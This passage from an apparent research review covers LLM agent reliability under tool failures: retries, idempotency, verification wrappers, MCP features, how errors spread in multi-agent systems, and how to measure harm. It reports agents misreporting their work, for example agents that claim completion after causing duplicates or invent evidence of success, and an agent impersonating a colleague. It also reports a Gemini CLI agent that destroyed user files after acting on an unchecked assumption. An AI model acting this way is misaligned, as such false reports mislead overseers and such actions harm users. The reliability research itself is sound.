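Many software libraries repeat failed calls by default. Li imitated this with a harness that made up to three retries, waited longer before each one, and showed the model only the final result. Averaged over the four models, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%.

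Suppose the $1,200 charge goes through but the reply is lost. The harness charges the card again and returns an ordinary receipt to the model. Most of these models would have checked for the first charge if they had seen that the reply was lost, but the harness hides this from them. These runs also used 30% fewer tokens and less than half the simulated time, so a developer who monitored only cost and speed would see an improvement.

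The harm comes from retrying when the outcome is unknown. In LIMBO, a rate limit or "service unavailable" error always means that the service did nothing, and the results barely changed when the harness retried only after those errors. Automatic retries are also safe for a charge with a working idempotency key, where they have an advantage over the model's own retries because the software repeats the request exactly.

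Turning off retries in one place may not be enough to prevent duplicate requests. In slides for a developers' summit in India, Munjal describes five layers between an agent and a service, each retrying on its own. If every layer repeats a failed call once, the service could receive 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, requests for a single charge.

### Advice and reflection

Li told the model that a timeout doesn't mean failure, and that it should check before repeating an action, reuse its idempotency keys, and report anything it couldn't confirm. This advice raised MAI-Code's exactly-once success by eight percentage points and Gemini's by three, but didn't help the two stronger models. It also increased token use by about a fifth.

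A general request to think about why a call had failed helped none of the four. Unlike the advice, it contained no information about what a timeout can mean.

### Checking before each retry

A wrapper is software that intercepts each tool call and can act before the model sees the result. Mansoor and colleagues built one for *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. It works as follows:

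1. Send the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply reports success or a definite failure, pass it on.
3. If the outcome is unclear, wait, then run a read-only check written for this type of action.
4. If the check returns "true", report success.
5. If it returns "false", send the request again with the same key.
6. If it returns "unknown", wait longer and check again.
7. When the permitted attempts run out, report failure.

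The third answer, "unknown", is for services whose lookups lag. A check limited to "true" and "false" would have to treat a charge that isn't visible yet as one that never happened. The check must also cover the whole effect. If it only looked for an invoice row, for example, it would pass even if the amount were missing. Developers have to write these checks by hand, because the wrapper can't determine a call's intended effect from the call alone.

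Taken literally, the published algorithm reports failure immediately after its last retry, without reading the reply. An implementation needs one more step to read that reply.

The researchers tested the wrapper on two tasks with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In the first task, the agent activated a customer's account and sent one welcome message. In the second, it recorded an invoice. They compared the wrapped agent with one that retried without checking. Each agent did each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out, and 25% had effects that were slow to appear.

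| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

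The wrapper clearly beats blind retrying, but the unwrapped agent had been prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. When Li tested a similar wrapper with agents that could decide for themselves, average exactly-once success hardly changed, because most of the models already checked.

The wrapper also left duplicates in up to 20% of runs, probably because the check sometimes read outdated data. Most of these runs still counted as successes.

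In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor et al. compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The simpler version did slightly better, with about 80% success and 20% duplicates, against 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. As in UndoBench, the timeouts came after the request had gone out, which favours an agent that never retries, so the result doesn't show that retries are useless.

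### LIMBO's guard

Li's guard uses the same check. It also attaches idempotency keys where a tool accepts them, waits out any documented lag before checking again, blocks repeats of risky writes that it can't check, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. The guard is under 200 lines of code and adds almost no calls or tokens, but it needs a machine-readable contract for each tool, including the lookup to use and its lag. Every LIMBO tool has such a contract, but a company would often have to write its own.

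The guard raised MAI-Code from 59% to 76%, level with the much stronger models. Across the four models, it eliminated duplicates after lost acknowledgements (9% without the guard), misleading server errors (21%) and interrupted batches (25%). It could not help with redelivery, and duplicates after late commits rose from 61% to 68%.

Part of that rise came from GPT-6 Sol, which was told that the guard would check before any identical retry. After late commits, the share of runs in which GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator fell from 12% to 3%, and the share in which it checked and retried rose from 59% to 88%. The guard's check can't detect a request in progress either, so the model's duplicate rate after late commits rose from 50% to 71%. Li recommends attaching keys without telling the model, or telling it that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

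The guard's average gain across all four models was four percentage points. Simple advice in the prompt came within 1.6 points of the guard, so a company with a strong model has little reason to build the guard for these faults alone. It is also unclear which of the guard's features matters most. When Li removed them one at a time for the two models that benefited most, the duplicate rate stayed between 35% and 39%, compared with 36% for the full guard.

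### Why perfect knowledge stops at 87%

Even a harness with constant access to the current state of every service reached only 80% exactly-once success, because it could not detect requests in progress. A harness that also detected those requests and waited for them to finish reached 87%.

Redelivery of writes that accepted no idempotency key caused nearly all the remaining failures (95% of 105 runs with duplicates). The harness receives only a success message, so it cannot prevent the second charge, and the service has to recognise the repeat. When every write accepted a key and the guard attached it, success rose to 99%.

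The 87% ceiling depends on how often each fault occurred. Judging by Li's numbers, about one run in six contained a redelivery. A company whose network rarely delivers requests twice would have a higher ceiling.

### Does the choice of harness matter?

Li also ran the tasks in three widely available harnesses. Without the guard, the duplicate rate was 27% in GitHub's Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes and 30% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, compared with 26% in a minimal harness running the same models. With the guard, all four rates were 28% or 29%. Before the main experiment, Li had registered a prediction that the guard would cut the rate to 2% or less in every harness.

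Token use differed much more. A run in Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 in the minimal harness, but was no safer.

These results don't mean that every harness is safe. The three products evidently did not repeat timed-out writes on their own, since duplicates after a lost acknowledgement were rare with most of the models. A harness with the automatic retries described above would produce far more duplicates. Li also limited all three products to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same introductory instructions, which removed some of the differences between them.

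### Matching the remedy to the fault

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested software that classifies each failure before choosing a remedy. It retries after a timeout, repairs rejected arguments, fetches outdated information again, and compares sources that disagree. It limits the number of attempts and verifies the result at the end.

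They used 100 simulated tasks, with faults that the software could detect and, in a separate test, wrong but plausible tool results:

| Method | Success, detectable faults | Success with one recovery attempt | Wrong answers given, silent faults | Calls per task, detectable faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, no recovery | 70.1% | Not tested | 15.2% | 1.6 |
| Retry | 94.5% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 2.2 |
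| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 88.2% | 15.5% | 3.6 |
| Diagnose, repair and verify | 98.8% | 94.0% | 0% | 3.3 |

Diagnosis helped most when the agent had few recovery attempts. With five attempts, every method that could recover had a success rate of at least 99%. The averages also include many runs without a fault. When a tool was unavailable, the self-healing software succeeded in 75% of runs and simple retrying in 64%.

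Verification uses about one call per task. Removing it made no difference for detectable faults, but without it the software gave wrong answers in 17.6% of runs with silent faults. A company could therefore save money by verifying only results that arrive without an error, although most results usually do.

The perfect score on silent faults is weak evidence of performance with real tools. The faults followed fixed templates, and each task came with an expected answer, so errors were easier to catch than they would be in practice. The main test also used no live language model. In a small follow-up that did use one, all three methods succeeded in every run.

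Babu and Agrawal's tools mostly look things up or calculate, which is why retrying looks good in their study and terrible in LIMBO. Repeating a stock query only adds one more call. For tools with irreversible effects, they recommend idempotency checks and possibly human approval.

### Undoing what has been done

A saga undoes completed steps when a long task can't finish. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies it to groups of agents. The system records the dependencies between operations as a graph and uses it to order the compensating actions that undo them. If a renewal had to be abandoned after the extension, for example, the system might restore the old end date and then refund the charge. It also stores the details needed for each compensation outside the conversation, because models tend to lose track of them in long tasks.

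*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats tool calls more like database transactions. Each tool has an adapter of about 17 lines of code, which lets the system handle effects according to their type. If information a step relied on is outdated, the system aborts the step and retries it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave a version that runs across several machines to future work.

Neither approach can make every action reversible. LIMBO's simulated tools are typical in this respect:

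| Action | Available remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a card | Full refund | Overdraft fees, two entries on the statement |
| Publish a post | Delete it | People may have read or copied it |
| Open a ticket | Close it as a duplicate | Someone may have started work |
| Insert a database row | Delete the row | Other programs may have used it |
| Start a deployment | Cancel it while it is queued or running, about a minute | A finished deployment needs another one to replace it |
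| Send an email or add a comment | None | The message itself |

A compensating action is also a write, so it can fail in the same ways as the original action. Suppose an agent refunds a duplicate $1,200 charge and the refund times out. In LIMBO, the agent can safely repeat it, because a refund names one charge, always covers the full amount, and fails with a conflict error if that charge has already been refunded. If the agent had instead added $1,200 of credit to the customer's account, a repeat could give the customer $2,400. Developers should make compensating actions idempotent wherever they can.

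Compensation also depends on timing. If the agent checks for a duplicate while the original request is still in progress, it finds nothing to refund, and the second charge appears later. Agents also rarely detect that they have caused a duplicate, as their final reports in LIMBO showed. Compensation therefore needs a later reconciliation that doesn't rely on the agent's report.

Some compensations can't be completed, for instance if the customer has closed the account that should receive the refund. The system then has to stop, keep a list of what it has and hasn't undone, and pass the case to a person. Few tests cover this situation, and the UndoBench experiments did not include one.

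### What the Model Context Protocol provides

The Model Context Protocol has a standard label, `idempotentHint`, for tools that a client can safely call again with the same arguments. In March, the protocol's maintainers explained that all its labels, including this one, are only hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server could wrongly label a tool that charges customers as idempotent, so clients must not rely on the label unless they trust the server. Tools without the label count as unsafe to repeat, but clients vary in how strictly they apply this default.

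The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts and argue that a feature that is useful only when a label is true belongs in software that can enforce it. By that standard, retrying a $1,200 charge requires a guarantee that software enforces, not just a label. A yes-or-no label also can't show that a tool is safe to repeat only with an idempotency key, or only until the key expires.

The newest version of the Model Context Protocol found, dated 28 July 2026, makes it harder to recover from a broken connection. Earlier versions let a client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken connection now loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again under a new identifier. Under the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* rules, the server should treat the closed connection as a cancellation and stop work as soon as practical.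 The server may already have charged a card by then, and the new identifier does not link the second request to the first.

None of the listed changes adds an idempotency key. In March, MarlzRana (2026) posted demonstration code that added one to tool calls. Another contributor replied that the protocol had no such field and that the idea had been deferred to a future proposal.

Developers can still build a key into their own tools. In announcing its July version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a tool that must keep state between calls create an explicit handle for the model to pass back. A billing service could use this pattern to prevent duplicate charges. The first call, which is safe to repeat, would reserve a payment number, and the second would charge the card at most once for that number.

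The July version also makes repeated requests part of normal operation. If a tool needs the user's confirmation partway through, the server returns a question, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A tool that charged a card before returning the question could charge it again when the client repeats the call. Developers should put every question before the first write, or save a record of what the tool has already done.

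### Status queries for long-running work

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension that provides the status query ordinary tool calls lack. The server can return a task identifier at once instead of making the agent wait for a slow charge. The client then keeps checking the task's status until the task is completed, failed or cancelled. The server must save the task before returning the identifier, and clients should save the identifier so that they can resume after a crash.

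This would help with many late commits, because the agent could see that its charge was still in progress. But there are several gaps:

- The server creates the identifier. If its first reply gets lost, the client has nothing to ask about, and the extension offers no way to list existing tasks.
- The server alone decides whether to create a task, so a client can't insist on one for an important payment.
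- The server doesn't have to honour a cancellation. Even after acknowledging one, it may complete the charge.
- "Completed" can include a refusal. If the billing tool returns an ordinary error, such as a declined card, the task still counts as completed, and the client has to read the result to find out.
- "Failed" doesn't prove that nothing happened. A server may mark a task as failed once its storage period has passed, whatever the card network did.

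Having the client choose an identifier before the first request, as with an idempotency key, would close the first gap. Li recommends that protocols add a standard key for writes that are unsafe to repeat, a status query for every write, and published limits on lookup delays and processing times. The Tasks extension partly meets the recommendation for status queries.

### Where should the key come from?

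AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, a guide for companies that build agents, rates the risk of leaving out idempotency as high. It advises developers to compute each idempotency key from the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request's contents, so that a retry produces the same key. It also advises them to pass the key to other agents and to any outside service that accepts it.

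The advice works well when a program repeats a saved request. If a language model might reword the retry, the harness should compute the key once and save it, as with the keys in Mansoor's wrapper. Including a line number from the order would give two genuine purchases of the same item different keys.

AWS further recommends storing the result of each operation under its key and checking for a stored result before running the operation again. For a card payment, the harness also has to reserve the key before it sends the charge. Otherwise two simultaneous retries could both find no result and both charge the card.

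## How does one fault spread through a long task or a group of agents?

A fault in one call can cause harm through later calls that work correctly. If a price lookup returns $840 instead of $1,200, the charge, the invoice and the revenue forecast will all use the wrong price. Faults are more likely to occur in long tasks, and there are more later steps for them to affect.

Faults can also spread when no value is wrong. An agent may treat a half-finished change as complete and build on it, or repeat a whole sequence of writes because one failed. When several agents work together, one may base its work on another's mistaken report.

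### A batch that stops halfway

Suppose an agent has to renew ten subscriptions at $1,200 each, and its billing tool accepts batches but no idempotency keys:

| Step | What happens | Wrong effects added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service charges five customers and stops, and the agent gets a timeout | None yet, but five charges are missing |
| 2 | The agent resends the whole batch, and all ten charges go through | 5 second charges, $6,000 in total |
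| 3 | The agent extends a subscription by a year for every charge on record | 5 extra years |
| 4 | The agent emails a receipt for every charge | 5 extra emails |
| 5 | The agent reports 15 renewals to a finance agent, which enters $18,000 in the accounts | 1 entry, $6,000 too high |
| 6 | The finance agent pays a reseller 10% commission on that sum | 1 payment, $600 too high |

One timeout led to 17 wrong effects. Every later call returned an accurate reply, so neither agent received another error. A lookup after step 1 would have shown which five customers had paid, so the agent could have charged only the other five. After step 6, refunding the second charges would correct only five of the 17 effects.

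If the agent had instead assumed the first batch was complete, five customers would have received a year they hadn't paid for, and the finance agent would have recorded $12,000 when only $6,000 had come in.

### Building on a step that failed

In July 2025, a user of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer, lost files in this way. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that the agent misinterpreted a failed command to create a folder and continued as if the folder existed. It then tried to move the files there, which overwrote all but one of them. Moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name, so each file would have replaced the one before it. Trying to list the folder's contents before the first move would have exposed the problem.

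The sequence comes from Gupta's own account on GitHub, which included a session log. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants*, the post is no longer online.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a test. A coding agent tried to enter a project's folder, but the command failed without any output. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared 21 steps after the mistake.

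### How early do errors enter?

Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, across seven models and three harnesses. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on track, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run had 27 steps. The median deciding error came at step 7, and the median first sign of trouble at about step 16. In 39% of failed runs, the deciding error left no steps for a correction. These judgements were made in hindsight, and an agent's failure to recover doesn't prove that it couldn't have.

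Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after that point. In the others, agents repeated the same approach, ran checks that could no longer help, invented evidence of success or repaired the wrong problem. Repairing the wrong problem took a median of 21 further steps. In these tests the extra steps mostly wasted computing time, but an agent using a billing tool could make another charge with each step.

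In the study, outside obstacles caused about 9% of the deciding errors, while unchecked assumptions caused 31%. It is therefore better evidence of how errors spread than of how often tool faults start them. It also covers old models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and visible failure was about two-thirds of the run. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. In ten runs the error began even earlier, when a manager agent garbled the team's task or replaced it with a different one.

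In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch errors in time. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief.

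### Which controls could reach these errors?

For each run, Wang and colleagues also listed the controls that could have seen the error and acted on it:

| Control | Share of runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
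| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent's own saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

These shares are estimates, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. An instance of Claude read each run and filled in the record, and the researchers have not yet had people check those records. They did compare 88 runs with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, and in 59% of them Claude placed the mistake within one step of the human label. The 74% for judges may also be too high, since the language models that judged AppWorld runs tended to accept a confident closing message as true.

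In 26 of 58 runs in one part of Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attributed the failure to an agent every time, so a fault in the model service produced false data about agents. This finding came from a text search and doesn't depend on Claude's reading.

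### Faults in messages between agents

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that groups of agents usually coordinate in free text instead of rigid message formats. A message can therefore lose half its content and still read normally.

*When Messages Go Wrong* measured the effects on 100 tasks, including online shopping, shop administration and software repair. It used three small or mid-sized open models and organised the agents in three ways. In the first, work passed from a planner to a worker, then to a verifier and a final decision-maker. In the second, a supervisor delegated to a worker and judged the result. The third was the same as the first, except that the worker also sent its evidence directly to the decision-maker.

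Of 15,882 runs that encountered a fault, 80% failed. This rate is partly due to strict grading, since a run could give the right answer and still fail if the expected evidence did not come with it.

The damage from a lost message depended on when the loss happened. For shop administration with DeepSeek V4 Flash, success rates in matched runs were:

| Lost message | Chain | Supervisor | Chain with extra copy |
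|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker | 91% | 95% | 87% |
| Tool result on its way back | 72% | 63% | 76% |
| Worker's evidence on its way to the next agent | 0% | 0% | 94% |

The first two designs failed when the evidence was lost, because the worker had finished using its tools and no agent fetched the data again. On the forum, software-repair and office tasks, no matched run succeeded under any design when the request or the tool result was lost.

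Across all faults, the chain with the extra copy succeeded in 53% of runs and the other two designs in about 3%. The test favoured this design because most of the faults hit the evidence message, and the injector did not affect the route used by the extra copy. Still, in a matched comparison, switching to this design fixed 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. The comparison did not include frontier models.

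About 21% of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning that the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. The share varied greatly with the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76% |
| Evidence corrupted but readable | 26% |
| Old message delivered again in place of the new one | 10% |
| Request lost | 2% |
| Evidence lost, or too late for its deadline | 0% |

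The most harmful fault also varied with the task. With the extra copy in place, corrupted evidence ruined nearly every shopping run but only 3% of the software-repair runs, while missing evidence ruined 53% of the shopping runs and all the software-repair runs.

The researchers also disturbed the network underneath the agents. A fixed delay reached the agents as a late message in 58% of runs and as a timeout in the rest. Duplicated packets never reached them as duplicate messages, because lower layers of the network discard repeats, but retries by software above those layers always did. In a separate test, duplicate messages made every unprotected run fail, and software that discarded the repeats raised success to 100%.

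### Faults in the model's replies

The model's own reply can also be faulty. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that alters these replies in 65 ways. Six basic faults, including errors, timeouts, truncated text and garbled characters, can affect the text or the tool call. Each can occur once, in the first three calls, in a random 30% of calls or in every call, which gives 48 configurations. Eight more combine several faults, and nine vary the position of a fault.

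The AgentChaos project tested five agent systems with four models. One of them, the coding system MapCoder, passes work down a fixed line from planner to coder to debugger. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lost an average of 49 percentage points on a programming benchmark across the faults. Three systems whose agents debate or revise their work lost 18 to 24 points. According to the AgentChaos package page, a single early fault lowered the score of a fixed line of agents by up to 84 points.

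The project page's own results show that the ranking of the systems changes with the model, although the page concludes that it is identical for all four. MapCoder is always the most fragile, but EvoMAC, one of the systems that revise their work, is the least fragile with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most fragile with each of the other three models. The results justify caution about fixed lines of agents, but not a general ranking of designs.

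Truncating a reply to 30% of its length did more damage than an outright error, which agents usually detected and retried. Diagnostic methods afterwards identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases.

### Passing and lasting faults

Retrying works best when the next attempt is free of the fault. In more than 4,300 of the 6,814 runs in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one of the model's stored numbers and left the damage in place, so every retry came from the same damaged model.

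On the only benchmark with several turns, agents that produced a malformed tool call still completed the task in 3% to 26% of runs, depending on the model. The agents that recovered either noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, or compared the call with the tool's required format. No agent recovered after the model repeated a single token up to its output limit, partly because the benchmark ended the run when a turn contained no valid action.

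### Where faults die out

Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in failed and successful runs, but agents responded to them in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The errors in successful runs may have been easier to fix, so this gap doesn't prove that responding to the signals caused the success.

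A later read can also repair a fault without anyone noticing the fault. Of 110 shop administration runs that lost a tool result, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that received no further table all failed.

*When Messages Go Wrong* then added a check to make such reads deliberate. The check compared the evidence with what the task required and, if anything was missing or inconsistent, fetched it again from the source. In the main test of this safeguard, the success rate with partly missing evidence rose from 56% to 100%. Resending the bad message would not have helped, because the copy would contain the same error.

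Reading again protects against a fault only if the second read is free of it. This protection rescued all 18 runs when corruption affected only the first evidence message in a chain, but none when it also affected the repeat deliveries. Reading again only after a failed check used 13% to 15% fewer web requests in fault-free runs than always reading again, without lowering the success rate.

A fault can spread partway even when the final result is correct. In one test of the chain with the extra copy, every faulted run succeeded, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. If that agent had been able to issue refunds, it might have issued one based on that evidence before the correct copy determined the final answer.

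Checking again later corrects an agent's mistaken belief but doesn't undo its earlier actions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Checking the recipient would have shown why no answer came, but the agent would still have had to change the account's name back.

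## How could the harm from duplicated and compounding actions be measured?

Most of the tests described so far count a second log line and a second wire transfer as one duplicate each. Sah and colleagues sort the effects in UndoBench into reversible, compensatable and irreversible, but their duplicate rate gives all three the same weight. Li also counts every extra execution once. These counts measure how often an agent repeats an action, but a company deciding whether to let an agent handle payments also needs to know what the repeats would cost.

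### What a measure of harm needs

The harm from a duplicate depends on several properties of the action:

| | Second log line | Second $1,200 charge | Second $50,000 wire transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Clutter | $1,200, perhaps overdraft fees | $50,000 |
| Reversibility | Delete the line | Refund the charge | Often depends on the recipient |
| Cost of compensation | Almost none | Staff time, perhaps a dispute fee | Staff time, perhaps legal costs |
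| Time until someone notices | Hardly matters | Perhaps until the next card statement | Perhaps until the next check of the accounts |
| Who bears the loss | Nobody | The customer, until the refund | The company |

Severity and reversibility are separate, since a $5 payment may be impossible to recover while a company can refund a $5,000 charge in full. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a safety layer that uses separate measures of the two to set how closely each tool call is checked. It scores the consequence of a mistake from 0 to 1, using a base value for the tool and a factor for the amount of money or number of records involved. Reversibility determines which precautions are available, such as a trial run for a reversible change or human approval for an irreversible one.

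Some losses grow until someone notices them. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. The list includes only overruns, so it doesn't show how common they are. Khan explains that a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before an operator steps in. At three cents an attempt and one attempt per second, the bill grows by $108 an hour. Duplicates may also go unnoticed for a long time, because agents in LIMBO nearly always reported the task as completed after causing one.

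Anyone measuring the harm also has to specify whose losses count. After a company refunds a duplicate charge, its own books balance, but the customer may still have paid overdraft fees, which a total of the company's losses would leave out.

The measure should also count work left undone. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* tested agents on airline tasks by making lookups fail before a write that depended on them. Agents made fewer unsupported changes when they had to stop, hand over the task or verify the information again, but these policies shifted the burden to human staff or fallback procedures.

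### An expected-harm formula

A simple estimate of the harm from duplicates is

expected harm = *N* × *u* × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*<sub>*s*</sub> × *d*<sub>*s*</sub> × *c*

where *N* is the number of writes and *u* is the share that end in an unknown outcome. For each hidden state *s*, *p*<sub>*s*</sub> is the share of unknown outcomes in that state, and *d*<sub>*s*</sub> is the share of those that the agent duplicates. The cost of one duplicate is *c*.

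Suppose an agent makes 100,000 writes and 0.5% of them, or 500, end in an unknown outcome. The shares in this example are assumptions, while the duplicate rates come from LIMBO:

| What happened to the write | Assumed share | Writes | Duplicate rate | Expected duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | 60% | 300 | 0.6% | 1.8 |
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 35% | 175 | 0.5% | 0.9 |
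| It took effect late | 5% | 25 | 56% | 14.0 |
| Total | 100% | 500 | | 16.7 |

Late commits make up one in twenty unknown outcomes but cause 14 of the roughly 17 duplicates. If every write is a $1,200 charge, customers overpay by about $20,000. If nine in ten writes are log lines and the rest are charges, they overpay by about $2,000 at the same rates. A company should therefore calculate the harm separately for each type of write and add the results.

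Separate calculations also matter because duplication rates differ between tools. Li found that when a write took effect despite an error or timeout, frontier models duplicated it in 1.5% of runs if it accepted an idempotency key, but in about 30% if it was non-idempotent and the agent could only look it up. If the writes without keys also do more harm when duplicated, multiplying the average duplication rate by the average harm per duplicate will underestimate the harm.

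The rates in the example apply only under certain conditions. LIMBO told agents to perform each action exactly once, and the 0.5% rate is for frontier models after a timeout. If all 175 lost replies reached the agent as server errors instead, the expected total would rise from 17 duplicates to 30, because those models' rate for that fault is 8%.

The formula also leaves out redelivery, which doesn't produce an unknown outcome. If the network delivered one write in 10,000 twice, then at LIMBO's 74% duplicate rate, this would add about seven duplicates per 100,000 writes.

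### How much do the assumed shares matter?

The share of late commits largely determines the result. The table keeps lost replies at 35% and takes any additional late commits from the requests that never ran:

| Share of unknown outcomes that are late commits | Expected duplicates per 100,000 writes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 10% | 31 |
| 20% | 58 |

Swapping the other two shares, so that 35% of the requests never ran and 60% lost only the reply, barely changes the total.

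The experiments don't provide realistic shares, because the testers chose which faults to inject. Iannillo and colleagues' analysis of public discussion threads separates lasting failures from passing ones, but not writes that took effect from writes that didn't. A company can measure the shares in its own systems by recording every unknown outcome and later checking the service's records for whether and when each write took effect. If 25 of 500 unknown outcomes were late, the 95% interval for the late share would be roughly 3% to 7%, corresponding to about 11 to 22 duplicates per 100,000 writes.

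These totals are averages over many periods. Zhang and colleagues point out that expected losses can be added even if the failures are related, but related failures make the actual losses vary much more from period to period. If most late commits occur during rare outages, the company may see no duplicates for months and then dozens in a day.

Counting missed writes as well as duplicates can reverse a comparison between agents. In LIMBO, agents completed 99% of tasks when the request had never run, which suggests about three missed writes among the 300 in the example. The agents in Retinraj's first test resent only 39 of 576 missing writes. At that rate they would leave about 280 of the 300 undone, though they caused no duplicates. They would do less harm than the LIMBO agents only if a duplicate did about 17 times as much harm as a missed write. That could be true of a large wire transfer,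 but probably not of a subscription renewal.

### Measuring harm that spreads

The formula treats each duplicate as a separate event, but one fault can lead to many later mistakes. To measure these, a tester can compare a faulted run with its fault-free twin:

extra harm = cost of harmful effects after the fault − cost of harmful effects over the same part of the fault-free run

Missing work counts as a harmful effect in both runs. The subtraction removes harm that the agent would have done anyway, such as a badly worded email that it sends in both runs. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, provides a theoretical basis for such comparisons. It defines harm using causal models and shows that a definition based only on what actually happened can't identify harmful actions in some situations.

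**Double counting.** Adding up the cost of every wrong effect can exaggerate the loss. In the batch of ten renewals described earlier, one timeout led to 17 wrong effects. Their costs add up to $18,600: $6,000 in second charges, $6,000 for the extra years of service, a $6,000 accounting error and $600 in excess commission. But the accounting error only reflects the second charges, and the extra years are what customers received for those charges.

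Working out each party's final position is more accurate. Customers have paid $6,000 for years they didn't order, and the company has overpaid the reseller by $600. If the company refunds the charges and cancels the extra years, the remaining harm is the $600, the unnecessary emails, any bank fees and the work of correcting everything. The number of wrong effects is still worth reporting, because someone has to find and correct each one.

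A faulted run can also differ from its fault-free twin by chance. Suppose half of all runs cause $100 of harm whether or not they contain a fault. In a quarter of pairs, only the faulted run will cause harm. If the tester counts the harm from those pairs but ignores the pairs in which the faulted run did better, the fault appears to cause an average of $25 of harm per pair. Counting both kinds of pair brings the average to zero, which is correct.

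In *TwinCheck*, Dai and Huang (2026) removed some of this variation when testing software that corrects an agent's tool calls. They recorded each agent's run once, then replayed its messages and actions exactly until the software made its first correction. In 159 tasks, the corrections turned 21 failures into successes and no successes into failures.

A fault tester could replay a run up to the fault in the same way. The model's later choices would still vary, so the tester should continue the run several times from that point, with and without the fault, and compare the average harm.

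**How far an error travels.** Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, describe the spread of errors with a simple model. Each step creates a new error with probability *g*, and a check catches an inherited error with probability ρ. If *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance that the work is wrong at step *t*, then

*m*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*m*<sub>*t*</sub>

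In this model, the gap between a faulted run and its twin is multiplied by (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ) at each step. The sum of the gaps is the average number of later steps that one fault spoils. With a 2% chance of a new error at each step, a fault spoils an average of 16 of the next 20 steps without checks, seven if checks catch 10% of inherited errors, and one if they catch half.

These numbers illustrate how much weak checks can help, but they aren't measurements of real agents. Work in the model is either right or wrong, and an error in an internal note counts the same as an error in a payment. Anand and Singh tested the formulas only on simulated data.

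Average loss can hide rare, large losses. The average is the same for a $10 loss in every run and a $100,000 loss in one run out of 10,000. Testing may also miss the large loss. If 1,000 runs produce no $100,000 loss, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), for an expected loss of up to $300 per run. Testers can look for such losses by injecting faults into the writes that could lose the most money, then weighting the results by how often those writes occur in practice. They should also report the largest losses alongside the average.

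### Counting the money

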